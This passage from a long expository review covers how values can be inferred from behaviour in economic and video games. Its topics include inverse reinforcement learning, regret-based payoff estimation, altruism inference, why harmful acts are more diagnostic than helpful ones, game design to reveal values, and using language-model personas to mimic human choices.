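A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't lead to the sensible explanation and may lead away from it. The fifth step is the least secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it without a formal proof. But the fourth step alone shows that simplicity can't be a reliable guide, because a sensible explanation could be at most slightly simpler than the alternatives. The argument applies even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching a second game would not help.

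If all these explanations predict the same behaviour, someone who only wants to predict the chess player's moves doesn't need to know which is true. But a friend who wants to help her needs to know whether to warn her about the queen, and a researcher who wants to know her values has to answer the same question.

The usual solution is to limit how irrational a player can be. If players choose better options more often than worse ones, they can't be perfectly irrational, and a player who wants nothing would choose at random. But a player could still want only to do exactly what they do. To exclude that possibility, the observer can assume that people want a few general things, such as money, safety or other people's welfare, rather than particular moves at particular moments.

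Both assumptions are plausible for human players, and researchers who infer values from games generally rely on something like them. The argument shows only that observers need such assumptions. The chess player's dismay at losing her queen would also be good evidence that she wanted to keep it, but only if the observer assumes that people feel dismay when something happens that they didn't want.

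### Recovering payoffs from repeated play

With suitable assumptions, researchers can infer quite a lot about what people value from their behaviour. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, used experiments in which people had played games for known payoffs. They treated one payoff as unknown, estimated it from the players' actions and compared the estimate with the true value. In one game, two people repeatedly chose at the same time. The table shows the first player's payoffs, with one replaced by x, and how often each outcome occurred.

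| | Second player chose Left | Second player chose Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose Up | x (7%) | 0 (4%) |
| First player chose Down | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

A traditional economist would assume that the players had reached an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The first player is then willing to mix Up and Down only if both have the same average payoff, which means x is about 13.7.

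Another method uses *regret*, the amount by which the player's average payoff falls short of what they would have earned by always choosing the best single action. If x were 13, the first player would have earned 9.20 on average, compared with 9.32 from always choosing Down, so the regret would be 0.12. This is the lowest regret for any whole-number value of x.

Nisan and Noti assume only that players are more likely to behave in ways that cause less regret. They give every possible value of x a weight of

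e^(−λ × regret)

and take the weighted average, where λ sets how strongly players are assumed to avoid regret. In the example, regret is 0.33 if x is 10 but 1.47 if x is 16. Values somewhat below 13 are therefore more plausible than values equally far above it. With λ at 3, the estimate is about 10.2, and the true payoff was 10.

The method did well overall, though not always this well. Across 108 sessions of such games, 82% of its estimates were within 3 units of the truth, compared with 75% for choosing the lowest regret and 69% for assuming equilibrium. In simulated advertising auctions with human bidders, 82% of its estimates were within 6 units, compared with 42 to 63% for the older methods.

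These experiments have an excellent ground truth because the experimenters set the payoffs. But Nisan and Noti assume that players wanted to be paid, and recover how much an outcome paid. If a player also cared about the other person's earnings, the method would treat this concern as part of the hidden payoff.

The values we infer also depend on the pattern of mistakes we assume. In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) studied people who saw each game only once. They treated each payoff as a payment plus some units of a good, and estimated the value of one unit jointly with how the players made decisions. Assuming equilibrium gave the worst estimates. The largest improvement came from a better model of players who don't think about what others will do. Economists usually treat such players as choosing at random, but Chui and colleagues allowed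 them to follow simple rules, such as choosing the action with the largest total payoff for everyone. Choices that look random under one model can therefore be evidence of preferences under another.

### Separating self-interest from concern for others

In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) look for the full set of preferences that fit an observed equilibrium, instead of a single best estimate. The smaller this set is, the more confident researchers can be. Each choice a player makes rules out preferences under which another choice would have been better, and observing more games can shrink the set further. Preferences that assign zero to every outcome always fit, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and multiplying all the preferences by a positive number doesn't affect the fit. Kuleshov and Schrijvers remove these ambiguities by requiring the numbers to add up to one.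 They show that a computer can efficiently find preferences that fit in many kinds of games, but only if the researcher knows how the game is structured, such as which players affect one another.

In the game of sending and keeping, a choice narrows down how much a player cares about others. Suppose a player values each outcome at their own earnings plus w times their partner's. If the partner sends, sending earns each player 20, which is worth 20 + 20w to the player, while keeping earns the player 30 and the partner nothing. A player who sends must therefore have a w of at least 0.5. If the partner keeps, keeping earns each player 10, which is worth 10 + 10w, while sending earns the partner 30 and the player nothing, which is worth 30w. A player who keeps must then have a w of at most 0.5.

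Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a similar formula to separate what players want for themselves from how much they care about others. In a group of n players, the total reward of player i is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ / (n − 1) × (sum of r for the other players)

where r is a player's *intrinsic reward*, which leaves out any concern for others, and λ (unrelated to the λ in Nisan and Noti's formula) is the player's *altruism level*. A level of 1 means that the player gives the others' average reward the same weight as their own, 0 means indifference to others and a negative level means wanting to harm them.

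In a single group, different combinations of intrinsic rewards and altruism can explain the same behaviour. A cook who passes ingredients to a colleague may enjoy passing ingredients or may want the colleague to succeed. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every player in two groups is enough to separate these explanations, provided that the other members of the two groups behave differently enough. For example, if the cook passes ingredients only to colleagues who benefit from them, enjoyment of passing ingredients can't explain the behaviour. With unlimited data, these observations would determine each altruism level exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant.

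They tested this on simulated players. In a kitchen game with three slightly antisocial cooks, two of whom worked each shift, they scaled errors so that random guessing scores 1. With the same number of recorded games, their method's error for altruism was 0.076 when it used data from only one pair of cooks and 0.008 when it used data from all three pairs. The error for intrinsic rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016. The researchers then used the results to design an AI partner that would care about a cook's success. When they used an older method with data from only one pair, increasing the partner's intended altruism did not help the cook and sometimes made things worse.

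The proof assumes that players know one another's intrinsic rewards and care equally about everyone they meet. The second assumption fails for someone who cares only about relatives. The formula also fits conditional cooperators poorly, and they are common. In the game of sending and keeping, it fits them only if w is exactly 0.5, and they would then be indifferent between the two choices. A researcher who used this formula on human players would therefore assign an altruism level to many people whose concern for others depends on how others behave.

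### Do these results explain the confusion between moral categories?

These theorems concern exact reward functions, whereas a classifier chooses from a short list of categories, so they don't explain why Starace and Soule's transformer identified only a third of moral alignments. An observer can identify a player's category without knowing their exact rewards, as long as the categories lead to different behaviour. The classifiers identified wealth-seekers almost perfectly, even though no record of play could have established whether a golden idol was worth 10 or 20 units to them.

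What limits a classifier is how much the behaviour of different categories overlaps. For two equally common categories A and B, the highest accuracy that any observer could achieve is

½ + ¼ × Σ |P(b | A) − P(b | B)|

where the sum runs over every possible record of behaviour b. If the categories always behave alike, this is 50%, and if they never do, it is 100%. In Manski's example, a third of selfish proposers offer 2.5, a third of fair-minded ones offer 6.67, and the rest offer 5. If the six types are equally common, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ¼ × (⅓ + ⅓), or 67%. Although an even offer reveals nothing about fairness, an observer can do much better than chance over the whole population.

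Neighbouring moral alignments probably overlapped a good deal in the dungeon, since some had the same scores for every response to an encounter. Similarly, the treasure hunter and the village lover have different rewards but make the same moves. But the overlap in the dungeon comes from one set of encounters, and there is no proof that it would persist in others.

Mistakes also matter, because a language model that plays an evil character badly can look like one that plays a good character well. Labelled examples help because the classifier can learn from them how players in each category behave, including their mistakes. The labels provide the link between behaviour and values that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour alone can't provide. But a link learned from one model's games may not hold for another model's.

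If two people acted alike in every possible situation, one from compassion and the other from duty, no researcher could use a game to tell them apart. Some economists would say the two people have the same preferences, because they treat a preference as just a pattern of choices. If a value is also a standard for judging what is right, as it is for Schwartz, the two may still hold different values. But few of the categories researchers use are this similar, since most call for different acts in at least some situations.

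## Do harmful acts reveal more than helpful ones?

One harmful act usually reveals more about a player's values than one helpful act, because most players seldom harm others but often help when they give up little by doing so. The difference comes from the rarity of the act rather than the harm itself, so a rare act of help that requires a large sacrifice can be just as revealing. A long run of ordinary helpful acts can eventually support an equally confident guess.

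Starace and Soule's transformer recognised evil characters more often than good ones. They explain this by claiming that harmful acts reveal more than helpful ones, and say that virtuous players suffer an "observability penalty". Their accuracy figures don't test this claim directly, because it is about single acts and the figures measure how often the transformer identified a player from a whole game. A direct test would need data on how often each kind of character exploited or helped someone, which they don't report.

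### What one act is worth

The *diagnosticity* of an act is how much it shifts the odds between two value categories. It equals the probability that a member of one category would do the act, divided by the probability that a member of the other would. If members of both categories do it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose players repeatedly choose between exploiting a character and helping one. Good players exploit 2% of the time, neutral players 10% and evil players 50%. These rates are invented, and each choice is independent of the others. If the three categories are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

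P(evil | one exploitative act) = 0.50 / (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.50) = 81%

P(good | one helpful act) = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.50) = 41%

The same calculation works for longer records.

| What the observer has seen | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One exploitative act | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| One helpful act | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Ten helpful acts | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
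| Seventeen helpful acts | 81% | 19% | almost 0% |
| Nine helpful acts and one exploitative act | 30% | 69% | 2% |

An evil player is 25 times as likely as a good one to exploit someone, but a good player is only about twice as likely as an evil one to help. One exploitative act provides 0.75 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify a player's category, while one helpful act provides 0.05. An observer has to see 17 helpful acts in a row to be as sure that a player is good as they would be that a player is evil after one exploitative act.

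Helpful acts rule out evil players quite quickly, but they are slow to separate good players from neutral ones, who help almost as often. Harmful and helpful acts therefore differ in how quickly they reveal a player's category, as long as the categories behave differently. If neutral players exploited only 2% of the time, as good players do, no number of helpful acts would raise the probability that a player is good above 50%.

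In the last row of the table, a player who exploits someone once in ten choices is probably neutral, because an evil player would have done so about five times. A single theft is therefore strong evidence of evil only if the observer knows little else about the player.

The share of evil players also matters. If only one player in 20 is evil and the rest are evenly split between good and neutral, an exploitative act raises the probability that a player is evil from 5% to 30%, but the player is still more likely to be neutral (58%). These proportions are probably closer to those in real video games, where most people behave decently. The exploitative act is still more informative than a helpful one, which would raise the probability that the player is good only from 47.5% to 51%.

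### Do good people harm less often than bad people help?

The example assumes that good players rarely exploit anyone while evil players help half the time. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people assume this kind of imbalance when they judge character. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment by Reeder and others that supports the proposal. Participants thought that, for a reward, a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly.

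For ability, people assume the opposite. Participants thought a very intelligent person could convincingly act stupid, but a very unintelligent person could hardly act brilliant. In 1987 John Skowronski and Donal Carlston used such assumptions to explain why people give extra weight to bad behaviour when judging morality, but to good performance when judging ability. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* classifies cheating on an exam as diagnostic of dishonesty, but does not classify refraining from plagiarism in schoolwork as diagnostic of honesty. Even habitual cheats probably write some of their own essays, so an original essay doesn't show that a student is honest.

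These experiments measured what people believe about honest and dishonest people, not how such people behave. If those beliefs are correct, harmful acts are better evidence than helpful ones; otherwise, observers give harmful acts too much weight.

There is a little evidence from behaviour. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, a single robbery was enough to identify a selfish player, but the instructions had forbidden some of the other types to rob. In Hodge and colleagues' game, 54% of the 97 students who helped the injured person rated care highest, hardly more than the share among all students, so helping revealed almost nothing about how a student ranked care. None of the four students who did harm had rated care highest, which fits the claim that harmful acts reveal more, but four is far too few to establish how often caring players do harm.

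The imbalance may not extend to everyday lapses. Rusconi and colleagues asked 48 Italian students how likely an honest person was to behave dishonestly and how likely a dishonest person was to behave honestly, then repeated the questions for 14 other pairs of moral traits. On average, the students rated lapses by the good person 5.6 percentage points more likely than good behaviour by the bad person. The pattern held when the researchers asked about frequencies instead of probabilities, described concrete acts such as omitting some information, or included North American participants.

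If these beliefs are accurate, ordinary good behaviour is slightly more diagnostic than ordinary bad behaviour. Suppose fair people behave unfairly 35% of the time and unfair people behave fairly 30% of the time. Unfair people are then 2.0 times as likely as fair people to act unfairly (70% against 35%), while fair people are 2.2 times as likely as unfair people to act fairly (65% against 30%). Rusconi and colleagues suggest that people expect lapses from good people as a form of self-protection, since it is safer to be wary of a decent person than to trust a bad one, in which case the estimates reflect caution more than experience.

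People's judgements of others depend on how extreme an act is, as well as on whether it is good or bad. Rusconi and colleagues describe a study by Wojciszke and others in which participants gave more weight to extremely bad acts, such as causing an accident and running away, than to extremely good ones, such as returning surplus change to a shop assistant. The difference disappeared for milder acts, such as jumping a queue or admitting ignorance to an examiner. In *Attention and weight in person perception*, Fiske had 126 students rate how likeable 16 people shown on slides were, and varied separately whether the behaviour shown was negative and whether it was extreme. Behaviour influenced the ratings more when it was negative, and also when it was extreme. Comparisons in games often mix the two factors because the harmful option is more extreme than the helpful one, as when players can either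 abuse prisoners or mend a cart.

Unusual behaviour can also be informative when it harms nobody. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory in Psychology* gives the example of a bus passenger who sits on the floor instead of a seat. Observers tend to attribute such behaviour to the person, because most people in the same situation would have no reason to do it.

A bad impression isn't always hard to change, either. In the repeated trust game in *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, one partner at first returned a lot of money and another returned little. Both then began returning a medium share. Players invested more in the partner who had improved, but did not invest less in the one who had become less generous. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people learn more from bad behaviour than from good, though it isn't a direct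 test of that rule, because a medium return is not much of a betrayal and players may have cared more about profit than about their partner's character.

### Prohibitions and duties to help

Another explanation uses a distinction that Starace and Soule take from the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg, between *negative duties*, such as not to deceive or betray, and *positive duties* to promote other people's welfare. Violating a negative duty requires a specific act, such as betraying someone, but players can fulfil a duty to help in many ways, including gifts, protection, assistance and sometimes leaving people alone. Starace and Soule conclude that evil characters' recorded behaviour is distinctive, while good characters' behaviour is hard to tell apart from everyone else's.

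If harmful acts do reveal more than helpful ones, the difference lies in the evidence itself and would hold for any observer. One betrayal is enough to show that a player isn't always loyal, but no single loyal act can show that they always are. Similarly, a player who walks past one injured traveller may still be generous on other occasions.

However, breaking a rule doesn't show which value motivated the player. A player may rob a merchant to get rich, to feed a starving village or to find out what happens next. The robbery suggests that the merchant's welfare ranks low among the player's concerns, but it doesn't show what ranks higher. This may be enough for an observer who only wants to separate good from evil, but it is much less useful for choosing among Schwartz's values, because the same robbery could express power, achievement or stimulation.

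How well an act separates the categories depends on how often members of each one do it, which the distinction also does not specify. If neutral players steal whenever it is profitable, theft does little to separate them from evil players, even if the rule clearly forbids it.

### Reading intention into harm

Observers may also interpret harmful acts differently from helpful ones. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In both, the chairman is told that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment. He says he cares only about profit, not the environment, and goes ahead. The programme harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had caused it intentionally, while 23%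 of those who read about the help said he had helped intentionally.

A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, while 30% said he had intentionally taken them out of danger when his order did that. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain why participants judged intention differently.

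Many later studies have found the same effect, but it may not be universal. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tested 416 Iranian students with 16 scenarios, half about harm and half about help, and did not find the effect. Twenty-six students read each scenario, enough to detect a gap as large as the original one but not a much smaller one.

This explanation concerns only the observer. The two chairmen have the same aim and are equally indifferent to the environment, so a reader who attributes an intention to only one of them has learned nothing more about what either values. If the chairman had not stated his views, however, the harmful decision would be better evidence of his values, whatever readers thought of his intentions, because it involves a trade-off. Approving a profitable plan that does harm would show that he ranks profit above avoiding that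 harm, while almost anyone would approve a profitable plan that also does good.

The effect Knobe found could make human observers overconfident about harmful acts, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would recognise evil players more accurately. Starace and Soule suggest that their classifiers may exploit the same asymmetry as human observers. But the classifiers learned to match records of play to categories the researchers had assigned, and those labels didn't involve human judgments of intention.

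### When harm reveals little

The dungeon experiment itself contains an exception, since the transformer recognised 28.0% of Neutral Evil players but 35.9% of Lawful Good ones. The gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that evil players are always easier to identify. The high score for Chaotic Evil may also be partly due to the language model's safety training.

Neutral Evil players may have done plenty of harm without showing which evil alignment they had. A fairer test of whether harmful acts reveal more than helpful ones would merge the nine moral alignments into good, neutral and evil. The transformer's errors give the claim some support. It labelled 18% of Neutral Good and 17% of Chaotic Good players True Neutral, compared with an average of only about 8% across the three evil alignments and Lawful Good, as inferred from the published totals.

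Harm is also weak evidence when players have little choice. If a game requires everyone to kill a guard to continue, good and evil players kill him equally often, so the diagnosticity is 1. Accidental harm is less of a problem in a long record, because a player who pressed the wrong button once is unlikely to keep doing so.

Role-play is harder to deal with. Suppose one in five good or neutral players chooses to play a villain, and then exploits others as often as an evil player does. (Nearly that share of Hodge and colleagues' students usually played evil characters.) With the original rates and equally common categories, one exploitative act then puts the probability of evil at 63% instead of 81%. A long run of exploitative acts rules out everyone except evil players and people playing villains, but it can't separate those two groups because they act alike. For every evil player, there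 are 0.2 good and 0.2 neutral players in a villain's role, so the probability of evil never rises above 1 / 1.4, or 71%.

### When help reveals a lot

Helping can reveal as much about a player's values as harming if it requires a sacrifice that few players would make. Suppose a player can rescue a merchant only by letting the gate to a treasure chamber close. If 30% of good players, 3% of neutral players and 1% of evil players would do this, a player who rescues the merchant has an 88% probability of being good. That is higher than the 81% probability that a player is evil after one exploitative act. Failing to rescue the merchant reveals little, because most good players would also go for the treasure. It lowers the probability that the player is good only from 33% to 26%.

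Even when helping requires a sacrifice, people may do it to look good. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who help partly because they care about others, partly for material rewards and partly to appear generous rather than greedy. Rewards and publicity can encourage people to help, but they also make it harder to tell why someone helped.

If other players are watching, for instance, the rescue rates might rise to 40% for good players and 20% for both neutral and evil ones. More players would help the merchant, but the probability that a rescuer is good would be only 50%. An observer who assumed the players were alone would still put it at 88%.

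## How can a game be designed to make a value visible?

To make a value visible, a game's designer has to create a situation in which people who hold that value would choose differently from people who don't. If helping a merchant with a broken cart takes no effort and earns a reward, a compassionate player and a greedy one will both help him. An observer won't learn anything new if the designer adds more merchants in the same position.

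Suppose a player's concern for others is w, meaning that they value each unit another person gains as much as w units of their own. The player can give up c units to provide another person with b. They help if w × b is greater than c, so the choice shows only whether w is above or below c/b. If giving up 1 unit provides 10, someone with a w of 0.2 and someone with a w of 0.8 both help. If the player has to give up 5 units to provide the same 10, only the second person helps.

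In practice, other things influence the choice, such as fear of retaliation, expectations about other players and a wish to look generous. Designers can remove or measure these influences in several ways.

### What a game lets players express

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) identifies four *affordances* in economic games, meaning opportunities that a situation offers for expressing a trait.

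| Affordance | Features of the game that create it | What players can express |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Power over the other player, conflicting interests, no later move for the other player | Concern for others whatever they do |
| Reciprocity | Moving second, or playing repeatedly | Concern for others that depends on how they have behaved |
| Temporal conflict | Playing repeatedly, or moving first when the other player can react | Self-control |
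| Dependence under uncertainty | Having limited power and choosing before others' choices are known | Beliefs about how others will behave |

Two traits from a six-trait model of personality illustrate the difference. People high in honesty-humility treat others fairly even when they could exploit them without retaliation, so a dictator's choice can reveal this trait. Columbus, Thielmann and Balliet (2019) describe it as the basic trait most consistently linked to prosocial behaviour in *Situational Affordances for Prosocial Behaviour*. Agreeableness, in this model, is a tendency to forgive people and keep cooperating with them even if they may be taking advantage. The ultimatum game can reveal agreeableness because a responder who receives an unfair offer has something to forgive, which a dictator does not.

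A game's payoffs also affect which values it can reveal. In the usual trust game, both players start with the same amount, so sending money can't make their earnings more equal, and an investor who cares only about equality has no reason to send any. In the ultimatum game, a narcissistic responder who accepts a low offer gains money but ends up with less than the proposer. Thielmann and colleagues therefore predict no overall link between narcissism and accepting offers.

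A meta-analysis of 770 studies tested the account on 51 traits. The average correlations between traits and prosocial behaviour across games ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Most of the traits reliably linked to prosocial behaviour were ones the account connects to an affordance, especially exploitation. The links are still too weak to classify individuals.

A later and more direct test, *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (Popov and Thielmann, 2024), gave the account mixed support. It measured 21 traits in a large German sample and combined them into four groups, one for each affordance. Each participant then played one role in one game for real money. One game, the *Spite Game*, resembles the ultimatum game, but a responder who rejects an offer still receives their share and only the proposer loses everything. In another, the *Volunteer's Dilemma*, each of four people can volunteer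 to take €2. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets €4, but if nobody does, they all get nothing.

| Trait group | Role in which it should matter | Variation in choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional concern for others | Investor in the trust game | 1.7% |
| | Member of a public goods group | 0.7% |
| Conditional concern for others | Trustee in the trust game | 0.4% |
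| | Responder in the Spite Game | 0.8% |
| Self-control | Proposer in the Spite Game | 0.2% |
| | Player in the Volunteer's Dilemma | 1.1% |
| Beliefs about others | Investor in the trust game | 1.5% |
| | Member of a public goods group | 1.8% |

Four of the eight predicted links were statistically significant: both links for beliefs, one for unconditional concern and one for conditional concern. But conditional concern also predicted the choices of investors and proposers, who had no earlier behaviour to respond to. The predicted links were hardly ever significantly stronger than the others. With about 400 people per role, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.17 between two correlations, and correlations in this field rarely exceed 0.20. The list of affordances is a useful checklist for designers, but the evidence that each affordance activates its own group of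 traits is weak.

### Taking away the other player's reply

The simplest way to separate generosity from caution is to remove the other player's power to reject the offer, which turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game. If the same person offers 5 units out of 10 in the ultimatum game and gives 2 in the dictator game, about 3 units of the first offer were probably strategic.

Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest's Dutch experiment used this contrast between groups, with different people playing each game. Using it to measure individuals is harder, because subtracting one noisy choice from another leaves mostly noise if the two are closely related. When two measures have the same reliability r and correlate with each other at c, the reliability of the difference between them is

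(r − c) / (1 − c)

Thielmann and colleagues put the stability of behaviour within a game at about 0.70 to 0.80 and the correlation between games at about 0.40. If stability is 0.75, the difference between a person's scores in the two games has a reliability of 0.58. If stability is 0.6, which is closer to some of the results for economic games reported earlier, the reliability falls to 0.33. A researcher who wants to know how much of one person's generosity is strategic therefore needs several rounds of both games.

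A researcher who only wants to measure concern for others can use the dictator game, which avoids the subtraction. But Popov and Thielmann cite an average correlation of just 0.32 between social value orientation and giving in the dictator game, even though the two are measured with very similar tasks.

### Choosing the price, and then the next game

A sacrifice is informative only if some people would make it and others wouldn't. If helping means giving up very little, almost everyone helps, and if it means giving up a lot, almost nobody does. The most informative single sacrifice is the one that about half the players would make.

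Choices that cost the player nothing are also useful because they show the direction of a preference, and comparing them with costly choices helps to show its strength. Rejecting an offer costs the responder money in the ultimatum game but nothing in the Spite Game, so even mild resentment can show in the Spite Game. Popov and Thielmann found that responders' minimum demand averaged €1.91 out of €5. Someone who rejects €1 in the Spite Game but accepts it in the ultimatum game dislikes the offer, but not enough to give up a euro.

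A designer can narrow down that strength quickly by using each answer to choose how much to ask the player to give up next. Suppose w lies between 0 and 1. The designer first asks whether the player would give up 5 units to give someone else 10. If the player agrees, w is above 0.5, and the designer next asks about giving up 7.5. Each answer halves the remaining range, so five answers locate w within about 0.03. Five evenly spaced amounts fixed in advance would locate it only within about 0.17.

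The method is sensitive to players' mistakes. Someone who answers correctly 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting all five answers right, and an error on the first question puts the remaining questions in the wrong half of the range. Repeating the early questions reduces this risk.

The same approach works for whole games. The treasure hunter and the village lover made identical moves when their game had a 50% chance of stopping after each move. The village lover always goes to the village first, whereas the treasure hunter goes there first only if the chance of stopping is below 80%. A designer who suspected that a player was one of the two would therefore need to set the chance above 80% to tell which. However, the designer has to think of both explanations beforehand, and a game that distinguishes these two players may not distinguish either of them from a third whom nobody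 has considered.

### Asking what players would do and what they expect

A player's reaction to one move shows little about how they would react to others. Researchers can therefore ask players to choose a response to every possible move, as in the contribution schedules that identify conditional cooperators. Popov and Thielmann asked trustees how much they would return for each of six possible transfers.

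They then averaged the six answers, which discarded much of the information in them. Suppose one trustee returns about half of whatever they receive, while another returns a third after the three smallest transfers and two-thirds after the three largest. Both average about 50%, but only the second returns a larger share to more generous investors. The change in a trustee's answers from small to large transfers would have been a better measure of conditional concern.

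These answers are also partly hypothetical, since the player hasn't been treated well or badly yet. Popov and Thielmann note that people are less likely to retaliate then. The method may therefore reveal a player's calm principles better than their anger.

Researchers can also ask players what they expect others to do, which helps to interpret their choices. In Popov and Thielmann's study of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 79% of players volunteered, but this may not show widespread generosity. At that rate, there was a 99% chance that at least one of the other three players would volunteer anyway, in which case an extra volunteer would give up €2 and help nobody.

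Whether volunteering reveals concern for others depends on how likely the player thinks each other player is to volunteer. The following predictions assume that players want to maximise either their own average payoff or the whole group's.

| Believed chance that each other player volunteers | Player who cares only about their own money | Player who cares equally about everyone's money |
|---|---|---|
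| Below 21% | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| 21% to 50% | Doesn't volunteer | Volunteers |
| Above 50% | Doesn't volunteer | Doesn't volunteer |

The two players choose differently only in the middle row. A researcher who asked people what they expected the other players to do would know which choices to treat as evidence of concern for others. If people volunteered despite expecting most others to do so, their choice would need another explanation, such as caution or a sense that everyone should do their part. Popov and Thielmann measured general trust with statements such as "Most people are basically honest", but general trust isn't the same as an expectation about three particular players. The wording of the question can also change the expectations people report, as the Dutch experiment showed.

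### Choices that nobody sees

People may act generously because a researcher is watching. *Preferences and constraints* (Pisor, Gervais and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that hides each choice almost completely. The player receives 30 coins, two cups and a die with three sides of one colour and three of another. One cup might belong to the player and the other to a stranger of the same religion in a distant community. Before each roll, the player silently picks a cup and a colour. If that colour comes up, the coin goes into the chosen cup; otherwise it goes into the other. The player rolls in private, so only the player knows whether they followed the rule.

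An honest player should put about 15 coins in each cup, but chance alone will put 20 or more in a given cup about 5% of the time. A player whose own cup holds 20 coins may therefore have been lucky. In a group of 100, however, an average of 16 coins in the players' own cups would be very strong evidence that some of them had cheated. Secrecy lets players act without fear of the researcher's judgement, but it also means the researcher can't tell whether a particular player cheated. The method can therefore compare the honesty of groups, but it can't reliably assign a value category to a person.

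Players may also feel watched when no human can see them. Researchers used this game to study whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing makes people fairer to distant members of their religion. A believer might follow the rules out of concern for the stranger or fear of the god, and researchers could not tell which from the division of coins.

The designer separately decides whether players are anonymous to each other. If neither player knows who the other is, the game removes reputation, friendship and old debts as motives. If only the chooser is anonymous, the choice can reflect what they think of the recipient. If the two are strangers who learn each other's names, the chooser may want to make a good first impression. Pisor and colleagues recommend deciding which of these motives the study is about before choosing a standard game. They also warn that anonymity may be unconvincing in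 a small community, where players know that the recipient must be one of their neighbours.

### Playing with neighbours in Colombia

When researchers want to know how people treat those around them, an anonymous game removes the relationships that matter. In a fishing community on Colombia's Pacific coast, Cody Ross asked 93 people to play three games with photographs of other residents. In an allocation game, players could keep coins or place them on the photographs. In a taking game, the coins were already on the photographs and players could take them. In a costly reduction game, players could pay to reduce what someone else received. Ross compared these choices with a record of who gave food or money to whom in daily life.

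In the allocation game, as in daily life, people gave more to relatives, friends and members of their own ethnic group. But residents who were short of food gave less often than others in daily life, while in the game, where everyone had coins, they were just as likely to give. An observer who saw only daily life could have mistaken their poverty for a lack of generosity.

The taking game revealed more concern for people in need than the allocation game did. Players tended to leave coins for residents who were short of food, unable to work or indigenous, and to take them from wealthier and physically stronger ones. Pisor and colleagues argue that this is because the taking game had enough coins for everyone, whereas players in the allocation game had to leave some people out. That is plausible, but players also kept coins in the allocation game by not giving them away, while in the taking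 game they had to remove them from a neighbour's photograph. Some players may have been more reluctant to take from a poor neighbour than eager to give to one. A version of the allocation game with enough coins for every photograph would separate these explanations.

Familiar faces also make it easier for players to connect a game with ordinary life. In Fiji, people who played games with familiar faces were two to three times as likely to relate them to their daily lives as people in neighbouring communities who played anonymous games. Without such cues, players make their own associations. Pisor and colleagues mention that a game can remind people of a temple's charity box and lead them to give more. They recommend asking players afterwards what they thought the game was about.

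### Instructions that make a language model choose as people do

In *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations*, Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025) looked for motives by searching for instructions that lead a language model to reproduce human choices. They had data from 68,779 people, mostly students, who had played five games. For a given choice, such as sharing 30% in the dictator game, one language model wrote a description of a character, and a model with that description as its instructions played the game. The first model then revised the description to bring the choice closer to the target. The researchers told the first model not to mention the game or directly imply the desired choice.

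The model made a narrow range of choices when given only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, but covered the full range of human choices when given the new descriptions. Descriptions with words such as "generous" led it to give more in the dictator game, and those with words such as "cautious" led it to invest less. The 50 most common keywords explained between 39% and 67% of the variation in the model's choices, depending on the game.

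This shows that certain descriptions are enough to make a language model act in certain ways. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that people who made the same choices had those motives. They argue that the model has learned from human writing how motives relate to behaviour, and that the keywords match motives researchers had already proposed. But both would also be true if the model had only learned how people usually explain generous or cautious choices. The ambiguity of the games is also a problem for this method. Describing a proposer as fair-minded or as afraid of rejection could produce the same even offer, and the search might stop at either description.

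The results may be more useful for choosing games than for explaining players' behaviour. The descriptions that worked for investors in the trust game overlapped with those that worked for a game of pure risk-taking, while the descriptions for dictators, proposers and responders formed another group. This agrees with the human evidence that an investor's transfer is a poor measure of concern for others. It also suggests an easy way to screen a new game before testing it on people: if descriptions of very different motives produce the same choice, the game needs another option.

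### Asking players for their reasons

Players' reasons can change how an observer interprets their choices. In Bolivia, Pisor and Michael Gurven showed members of the Tsimane', an indigenous people, photographs of strangers from their own and other groups. Players were 60% less likely to give a coin to someone from a group that they thought had good access to markets. In interviews, they often explained that they wanted to give to those in greatest need, and the Tsimane' generally see themselves as poorer than other groups. Without the interviews, their choices would look like favouritism towards their own people.

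The explanation may be true, or it may be a respectable way to describe favouritism. Xie and colleagues note that people often give confused, biased and inconsistent answers when asked why they acted. A stated reason is most useful when it predicts a choice the player hasn't made yet, so a further choice could test this explanation, for example between a poor stranger from another group and a well-off Tsimane' stranger. People motivated by need should choose the poor outsider.

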